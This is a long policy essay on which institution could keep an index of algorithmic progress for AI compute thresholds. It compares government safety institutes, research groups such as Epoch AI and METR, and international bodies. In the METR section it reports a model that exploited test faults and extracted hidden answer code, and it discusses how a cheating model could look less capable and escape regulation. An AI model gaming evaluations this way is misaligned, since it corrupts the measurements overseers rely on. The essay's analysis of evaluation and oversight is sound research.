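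In April 2026 the White House made the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, resign within days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May, while the White House was completing an executive order on AI, officials told the centre to take down its announcement of the three new agreements. In June, after President Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in since, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November.

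The centre hasn't stopped publishing entirely. NIST's website carries the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance on AI incidents that the centre helped write in October. There may be an innocent reason why the assessment was of a Chinese model. But a government that published only its rivals' results would give the public a selective picture, and an index needs data on all developers.

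In October the White House also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and its National Cyber Director (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people hope these closer ties will bring the centre more attention and money. They would be a serious problem for an index, because the people with the strongest political interest in the number would supervise those calculating it.

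The Commerce Department has also weakened its written protection. On 19 August 2026 it issued a new scientific integrity policy without the old ban on political interference. According to a critical letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), the department also dropped its commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. The policy also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Census Bureau, which weakens the case for two of the statistical agencies that might otherwise keep the index.

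### New American tests, and who runs them

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order did not give this job to CAISI, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the agencies might build on CAISI's evaluations.

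A threshold based on ability doesn't need an efficiency index, because it covers any model that scores well, even one trained with little compute. So the federal government currently has little use for an index, and the EU and California are more likely to want one. The classified benchmark would also fail the test of openness, since no outsider can repeat it.

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to have "independent auditors" check whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The reported terms don't cover training compute. An auditor already inside a company could in principle check its compute records for an index, though the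 company could refuse. The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the accord.

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the President and his chief of staff and is meant to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead. Nobody has asked it to measure algorithmic progress. If it took over that work, the director of national intelligence would answer to the President for an index that affects American companies.

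### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers and inspect their models, whereas the British and American bodies have to ask. The office's task is set by law, so changing that task requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, although the Commission can reorganise its own staff.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
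|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Government decision | Commerce Department decision | AI Act and Commission decision |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, for purposes in the Act |
| Who can change its task | Ministers | Commerce secretary, White House | EU legislators |
| Regulates developers | No | No | Yes |

If the AI Office kept the index, the Commission would do all five jobs, from collecting the data to enforcing the law. The office would also have an interest in the result, because each fall in the threshold would give it more models to supervise. It might prefer a method that shows slow progress if it were overworked, or fast progress if it wanted a bigger budget.

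The Commission has separated measurement from enforcement before. Eurostat, its statistical office, checks the deficit figures that other Commission staff use to enforce the EU's budget rules. The Commission could similarly place an efficiency index outside the AI Office, though both the index staff and the AI Office would still answer to the same commissioners.

### A trend the British institute has published

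Britain's AI Security Institute has already produced something close to an official measure of AI progress. In May 2026 its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported how quickly models were improving at hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website.

The measure is a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, where "length" means how long a human expert would need. The institute works it out in four steps:

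1. It gives every task a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates it estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve through the best models over time, which gives a doubling time.

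In November 2025 the doubling time was 8 months. In February 2026 the institute estimated it at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute didn't know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

This was partly because its test had become too easy. The longest task took a human 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once the institute lifted the token cap. Success rates without the cap were so high that the institute couldn't calculate a time horizon. The capped figures are comparable over time but understate what the models can do.

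The institute checked its result against METR's tests of software tasks, which gave a doubling time of 4.2 months. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because different people wrote the tasks, but both measures rely on human completion times and can share that weakness.

### What the revision would have done to a threshold

Dividing a compute threshold by a time horizon would be a mistake, because models complete longer tasks partly because developers train them with more compute, which an efficiency index has to exclude. But the revision gives a realistic idea of how much a keeper might have to change its estimates within a few months.

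Suppose a law had set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in November 2024 and, unwisely, lowered it in line with the cyber trend.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth since November 2024 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8x | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| February 2026, old rate | 8 months | 3.7x | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| February 2026, new rate | 4.7 months | 9.1x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

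Developers would have expected a threshold of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February and got 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer that had planned a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below the threshold would have been above it because of a correction it couldn't have predicted.

Even a stable trend depends somewhat on which models are included. When the institute left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over the 15 months to February, that means growth of 12.6x to 8x, and a threshold of 7.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with a model in that range would have a strong incentive to dispute which models belonged in the data.

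By May the keeper would have been in a worse position. The institute could accurately write that it was "unclear" what the new models meant, but a keeper under an automatic trigger has to publish a number. If the best models can already pass the test, the keeper can state only a minimum for their progress. If it published that minimum, the threshold would stay too high until someone wrote harder tasks.

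The institute could turn its tests into an efficiency index by choosing a fixed level of ability, such as a time horizon of 16 minutes, and recording each quarter the least training compute used by any model that had reached it. This would avoid the problem of tests that are too easy, at least for old levels of ability. The index would still cover only hacking, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need other tests.

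To keep the index, the institute would need to know how many operations went into training each model, which its tests don't measure. It found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested first and completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished before. An index keeper would have to record the compute for each version separately, including any extra training.

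### What an institute does better

The institute published estimates in November, February and May, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis took 24 years to adopt the regression method for computers. When the institute's tests became too easy for the models, it noticed, explained the problem and started writing harder ones. A statistical agency that had bought the tests from a contractor might have kept publishing a smooth but meaningless series.

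Safety institutes can also employ people with security clearance. Cleared staff in secure buildings are harder for foreign spies to steal from, which partly addresses developers' worry about trade secrets. They can also see intelligence about foreign developers who would ignore a questionnaire. The American centre already assesses Chinese models, and both governments exchange methods through an international network of institutes. But outsiders can't check an estimate that rests on secret intelligence, so a keeper should probably use the intelligence to look for errors and leave it out of the published value.

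### Promoting an industry and measuring it

The American centre has the more obvious conflict of interest. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, beginning with spreading AI through the US economy and shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. NIST's budget plan for 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, partly to secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", according to a June presentation by NIST (2026). If the centre kept the index, staff whose budget grows with the success of American AI would be calculating a number that would put more American companies under regulation if it rose.

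The conflict is milder in Britain, where a separate unit backs British AI companies. The October budget gave that unit £140 million and the institute £120 million (Professional Security's *Budget comments*). But the institute's leaders are close to politics. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the same time, as the UK government noted when it launched the trends report. Since September 2026 she has been the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). There is no sign that this has affected any result, but the institute could still have trouble persuading people that its index was neutral, just as a national statistician would with inflation figures while advising the Prime Minister on economic policy.

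### The four tests

Both institutes are publicly funded, so they are formally independent of developers, but in practice they depend on developers for access to models. If an institute published an index value that a developer disliked, the developer might take longer to answer its next request for access. OpenAI has lobbied for the American centre to have more money and responsibilities. This may simply reflect respect for the centre's work, but the keeper of the index shouldn't need the support of a company it measures.

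The institutes have better access to data on capability than on compute. They can get some models before release, which no statistical agency can, but they have no legal right to compute figures. Another country's government can interrupt even voluntary access, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. Of the three, only the AI Office can require access.

The British institute does well on openness. It disclosed its cap, its shortage of long tasks and the effect of dropping each model. It would have good reason to keep the tasks secret, because developers could train on them. An outsider could then check the reasoning but not rerun the test. The American centre can't meet the openness standard while the White House decides what it publishes.

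Neither institute has much protection from political pressure, because neither has a head with a fixed term or a timetable of releases that a minister would have to break in public. Writing them into law, as Obernolte proposes for the American centre, would make them harder to abolish. That alone wouldn't protect them from pressure, since a fixed term in law didn't protect the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

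The British institute looks more useful supplying test results to the index's keeper than keeping the index itself. It could measure capability and report when a test had become too easy, while a body with legal powers and a head protected from dismissal collected the compute figures and certified the result. This would also limit the damage if a government pressured the institute, because the keeper could compare the institute's scores with public benchmarks before using them. The American centre could do the same only if it were free to publish again.

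## Could an independent research group keep it?

Groups outside government already produce most of the public measurements of AI, including nearly every published estimate of algorithmic progress. A legislature that wanted an index quickly could adopt one of these estimates without setting up a new agency.

### Four groups that measure AI now

Epoch AI publishes databases of AI models, with its own estimates of their training compute, and runs capability tests. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more. These donations add up to about $50 million since 2022, about 96% of it from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the EU AI Office and Britain's science department.

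METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and publishes its code and raw data. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though developers give it "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without paying. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice.

Stanford University's AI Index has published a yearly report since 2017, mostly compiling other people's figures on research, investment, test results and laws. Google and OpenAI have been among its supporters, and its steering committee has included a co-founder of Anthropic and a senior Google executive. Epoch AI worked with the AI Index on estimates of model training costs. If the two published similar compute figures, the match would be weak confirmation, because the figures might come from the same source.

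MLCommons is an industry consortium funded mainly by membership fees, and its members include Google, Nvidia, Intel and Meta. In its best-known test, MLPerf Training, companies measure how long their machines take to train a given model to a set quality. They run the test themselves, and competitors then inspect the submissions. In the main division everyone trains the same model, so a faster time mostly reflects better chips and software.

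Another MLCommons test, AlgoPerf, comes closer to an efficiency index. It fixes the hardware and compares training algorithms, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters. In the first competition, in 2024, a team from Meta won with a method about 28% faster than a well-tuned standard one. The test cleanly measures one ingredient of algorithmic progress, on fairly small models, but leaves out better training data and model designs. The inspection by competitors is worth copying, since a rival has the skill and the motive to find a false claim. However, MLCommons could hardly keep an index that decides which of its own members a law covers.

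### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

In January 2025 a contractor complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The mathematicians, more than 60 of them, had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

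Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it was responsible for failing to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, because nothing in the agreement prevented that. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems, but it couldn't show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent.

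Whether the access had helped OpenAI's score remained in dispute. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. A developer could still use them to choose between versions of a model, and the contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI did use them for validation. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's report was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't "vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the withheld problems.

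When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the model, and it scored about 10%. The December figure could still be correct, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated, and Epoch AI used a newer version of the problem set. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Epoch AI later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models. It promised to own its future benchmarks, give all companies equal access and disclose sponsors from the start. Its funding page now lists its larger engagements with AI companies, including an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI in 2026.

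These are sensible repairs for a research group. I would be stricter with an index keeper, since the FrontierMath contract gave a company a say over what the group measuring it could tell the public about the group's own funding. A law could forbid the keeper from signing such contracts.

### METR's task lengths

METR's 50% time horizon is the same kind of measure as the AI Security Institute's for hacking, but it covers mainly software tasks and gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR (2026) explains, it runs each model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve:

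chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when t equals h.

Until 3 March 2026 the calculation also penalised large values of β. This made every curve slightly too flat, and for the strongest models a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. METR had added Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model, 11 days earlier. If a legal duty had applied to models with horizons of at least 10 hours, a model first measured at 12 hours could have fallen to 9.6 and become exempt within two weeks.

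METR found the mistake, corrected it and published an analysis of what else might be wrong. Defensible choices of method matter more than the mistake did. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. When it counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's results. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

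METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

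| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR published all three and called none of them robust. That was right for a research group, because readers learn more from all three than from one, but a law needs a single number. Suppose an index tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach a 24-hour horizon, and the record was 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with Sol's results, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would raise the index from 1 to 5 under two of the treatments and leave it at 1 under the standard one. A rule about cheating would therefore determine whether the threshold was 2 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

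The standard rule might also let a developer escape a legal duty because its model cheated. A model that cheats can get a lower score, which makes it look less capable.

METR doesn't claim to be a regulator. OpenAI had to review and approve the report on Sol, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also doesn't promise to test every important model, though an index keeper would have to. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no value for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

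### Credit ratings in American law

American regulators have relied on private measurements before. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. This let the regulators use existing ratings of thousands of bonds without paying for them.

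In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, went further by using grades in its capital rules. A broker has to hold enough capital to pay its customers, and when it counts bonds towards that capital, it must deduct part of their value in case prices fall. The SEC allowed a deduction of as little as 2% for a short-term bond with high grades from two "nationally recognized" agencies, against 15% for many other securities. On $100 million of bonds, high grades could therefore let a broker count $13 million more towards its capital. The SEC didn't define "nationally recognized", so its staff decided which agencies qualified, and for years three of them had nearly the whole market.

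By then the agencies had begun charging bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer could take its business to whichever agency gave the better grade, and the rules made a good grade valuable even if investors didn't believe it.

The weakness became obvious in the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Because so many rules and contracts referred to ratings, the downgrades forced many holders to sell or raise capital at the same time.

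In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and remove that reliance. The SEC didn't take ratings out of the broker rule until December 2013. It largely replaced them with another private judgement, this time by the regulated broker, who assessed under written procedures whether a bond carried minimal credit risk.

The act also made the agencies easier to sue over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Some asset-backed bonds could not be sold without those quotations, so the SEC had to waive the requirement within days to keep the market open. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff would have even more reason to refuse, so a law that relied on its index should protect it from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

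An efficiency index would avoid part of this problem. Developers wouldn't have to pay for it, and one value would apply to all of them, so none could shop for a better one. But bad credit ratings eventually come to light when borrowers default, and no comparable event would expose an index that was too low.

### Private verifiers in California and Illinois

Two states have recently given private AI assessors a legal role. In one of them, California, Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. The other, SB 813, lets the Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria.

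An applicant must set out the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. It may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report changes in its funding every year. The agency must write procedures for suspending a verifier, taking account of conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

No developer has to hire one of these verifiers. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the act's standards counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813*, an earlier draft would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption, which would have made a private certificate valuable in roughly the way the SEC's rule made ratings valuable.

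An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must be competent and share no financial interest with the developer. But the opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the state does not require auditors to be licensed and has no board to discipline bad ones.

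Neither state asks these bodies to measure algorithmic progress, though Illinois could add compute figures to its compulsory audit. California's criteria would be a reasonable starting point for choosing the index's keeper, but the keeper should take no payment from developers at all.

Supervision also costs money. California officials expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the register under a 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Epoch AI's largest grant that year was $8.5 million, so checking the private verifiers could cost a state about as much as running a research group.

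### What money, contracts and recognition could fix

METR is more independent of AI developers than Epoch AI because it refuses their money. Epoch AI works for several developers and holds semiconductor and AI stocks. Its donors are a subtler problem. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was another donor, Jaan Tallinn. There is no sign that either has influenced Epoch AI's figures, but a developer that disliked the index would certainly point to their investments.

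An endowment would help most here. If the keeper cost $5 million a year to run and spent 4% of its fund annually, it would need $125 million. The government could raise that with a levy on all large developers, paid into a fund they don't control, and the keeper could invest it in government bonds.

Money wouldn't stop staff from leaving. Barnes, METR's founder, has said that it has to compete with the developers for researchers. In April 2025 Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had written some of the main papers on algorithmic progress, left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, now works at METR. Because there are so few specialists, the keeper and the group checking it might hire from each other. A contract could at least require a waiting period before the keeper's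 senior staff joined a developer.

Access to data is the weakest point. A research group can't compel anyone to provide figures, and recognition by a state wouldn't change that unless the law added that power. It would be simpler for a statistical agency to collect the figures. CIPSEA, the American law on statistical confidentiality, lets an agency appoint outside researchers as its agents, who face the same criminal penalties for leaking as its own staff.

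METR already handles secrets carefully. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models and a log of near-misses. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an auditor found its security controls suitably designed at one point in time. An index keeper that held every developer's compute figures would need the stricter version, which tests whether the controls work over several months, and probably government help against foreign spies.

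Research groups do best on openness. Outsiders can download METR's code and data and dispute its curve, which would be harder with any ministry's working papers. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and an index keeper would have to do the same.

A president can't dismiss the head of a private nonprofit for publishing a number, as he might the head of a government agency, but a government can cancel the nonprofit's contract or withdraw its recognition. The EU AI Office already pays both METR and Epoch AI, so if either kept an index for the AI Act, the enforcer would be its client. The contract should therefore come from a body that doesn't enforce the threshold, run for at least five years and give the government no right to see or approve a value before publication. It should also require the keeper to deposit its code and data with a successor, in case the keeper's donors lose interest.

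Epoch AI might not want the job. It makes no policy recommendations, though it says it might point out that keeping a regulation's scope limited would require raising the compute threshold. Certifying a number that automatically lowers the threshold would be a much more political role, and courts may limit the legal force of a private body's number. A research group looks better suited to calculating the index under contract, while a public body collects the figures and certifies the result.

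## Could an international body certify it?

A better training method found in one country soon reduces the compute that developers need everywhere. Suppose a capability level first took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, and later an American developer reaches it with 5 × 10²⁴ and a Chinese developer with 2 × 10²⁴. An index based only on American developers would be 20 and a worldwide one 50, so a compute threshold adjusted by the American index would be 2.5 times too high. A national keeper could only estimate the Chinese figure, but an international body might be able to ask for it.

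Some international bodies summarise research for governments, some certify measurements, and some help change treaty limits.

| Job | Best precedent | Who has the last word | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Governments, line by line | Every five to nine years |
| Certifying a number | International Bureau of Weights and Measures | The bureau, using national laboratories' data | Monthly, for world time |
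| Changing a limit | Montreal Protocol | The countries that joined the treaty | Expert review at least every four years |

### Summarising the research

Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Its scientists assess research that others have published. Governments accept the full reports as a whole, but they must agree on every sentence of each Summary for Policymakers. The authors attend these approval sessions to check that each changed sentence still fits the evidence.

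This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, while negotiators were arguing over which countries should cut the most. The underlying chapters kept the material. An efficiency index is a single number, so a government couldn't remove parts of it, but under a consensus rule it could block publication.

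The IPCC is also slow. More than eight years passed between its last two synthesis reports, and at 3x a year algorithms would improve about 6,600-fold in eight years.

Even so, climate treaties use the IPCC's numbers in legal formulas. To compare gases, they multiply each one by a factor that converts it into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The IPCC first put methane's factor at 21 and later raised it to 25 and then 28, so 10 million tonnes of methane would have counted as 210, 250 or 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a revised factor applied only to targets that countries adopted after the revision, so the IPCC could correct its number without changing any country's existing obligations.

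The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers decide the content, so governments have less control over it than over an IPCC summary. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

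The February 2026 edition gives a range of 2 to 6x a year. Over two years, that would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a regulator can only enforce a single number.

The UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and its yearly reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

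The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The report covered seven areas, including economics, security and human rights. The first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

The UN report noted that the complexity of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. It also called for independent evaluation and common standards. But the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

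The panel could still help an index's keeper by settling definitions, for example by recommending whether legal thresholds should follow catch-up or frontier progress. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so its agreement with the International AI Safety Report would be weaker confirmation than agreement from a body with separate leadership.

### Certifying a measurement

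An 1875 treaty created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris. The bureau calculates Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time, from about 450 atomic clocks in some 80 laboratories. Every month it tells each laboratory how far off its clock was. Better clocks get more weight in the average, up to a cap, so no single clock can dominate.

American law defines standard time by this international scale, as the Secretary of Commerce interprets or modifies it. A national law can therefore rely on a number that an international body computes and still leave a domestic official responsible for applying it. However, clock laboratories gain nothing if a second is slightly longer. An index that follows the model trained with the least compute also gives all the weight to one developer's figure instead of capping it.

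The bureau also supports a system for checking national laboratories against each other. Under an arrangement from 1999, they measure the same object in turn, and each reports its result and uncertainty before seeing the others' results. A common way to combine the results is a weighted average:

reference value = Σ(xᵢ ÷ uᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ uᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is a laboratory's result and uᵢ is its uncertainty, so a laboratory that claims half the uncertainty of another gets four times the weight.

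Governments could use this method to test the people who count training compute. Suppose three institutes receive the same logs from one training run and report 4.0, 4.2 and 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The reference value is 4.22. The third institute's figure is 0.98 above it, but at the usual 95% level its stated uncertainty accounts for a gap of only about 0.75. The institute has either made a mistake or claimed too much precision.

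A comparison like this would quickly expose differences between the three institutes' counting methods, but it wouldn't show whether the logs were genuine, because all three could get the same result from false logs.

The bodies most likely to run such comparisons already meet through a network that governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

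The new name fits the network's work. For its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, partly to learn how small differences in method affect results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision.

This is useful practice for measuring capability, but the network is not based on a treaty and has no power over developers. The American centre's mandate would also give it a reason to object if the network had to certify an index for EU law.

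### Lowering a treaty limit

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. Its members have repeatedly tightened those limits, so it is a better guide to an AI threshold that falls over time than the American export rules, whose thresholds kept rising.

At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Any member can then propose an adjustment, meaning a change to the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. Members must receive the proposal six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, the adjustment needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

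An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed to add HFCs, a group of refrigerants, in 2016, and the United States ratified that amendment in 2022.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that industrialised countries would cut their consumption of the main CFCs to 50% of the 1986 level by 1995 and 15% by 1997, and end it in 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they tightened the schedule to 25% by 1994 and zero by 1996, apart from essential uses. This cut the total an industrialised country could consume from 1995 to 1999 from 1.45 times its 1986 amount to 0.25 times. The change took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

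The experts reported and governments then chose the numbers, with no index triggering the decision. Large chemical companies had also developed substitutes, so they could gain from a ban on the old product. An AI developer has no comparable reason to welcome a lower compute threshold, except perhaps that it would burden smaller rivals.

The Montreal Protocol also has a check that an AI treaty would lack. Countries report their own production, but scientists can test those reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air measurements can't show how many operations a training run used. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it spent a month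 training one model or answering customers' questions.

### A draft treaty with a technical body

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that uses compute limits directly. Aaron Scher also produced the 60x estimate of algorithmic progress. He and his coauthors believe AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, so they want to stop its development until somebody knows how to make it safe.

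The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. For models that already existed, the treaty would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and his colleagues set the ban's threshold at a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP they give for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. That margin would last a year if algorithmic progress ran at 3x a year, about seven months at 6x and about three months at 60x. The treaty would also restrict research into methods that greatly reduce the compute needed, which could make the margin last longer, but nobody has tested how well such a restriction would work.

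A Coalition Technical Body would keep the limits up to date. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, it would receive supervised access to the code and data, and an estimate of the number of operations. Scher and his colleagues expect that watching these runs would keep it somewhat informed about algorithmic progress. It could also test new models to revise the limits, according to MIRI's *Summary*, but the details would stay secret unless its director thought publishing them would reduce the risk of extinction.

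An Executive Council would sit above it, initially with only the United States and China as members. The director could change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Each council member would have a veto.

Thirty days is a sensible length for an emergency change to the limit. The power is for a sudden breakthrough, since routine progress of 6x a year improves algorithms by only about 16% in a month and could wait for the council. But if the director cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and one government refused to extend the change, the limit would return to 10²⁴ on day 31. A developer that expected the refusal could postpone its run for a month.

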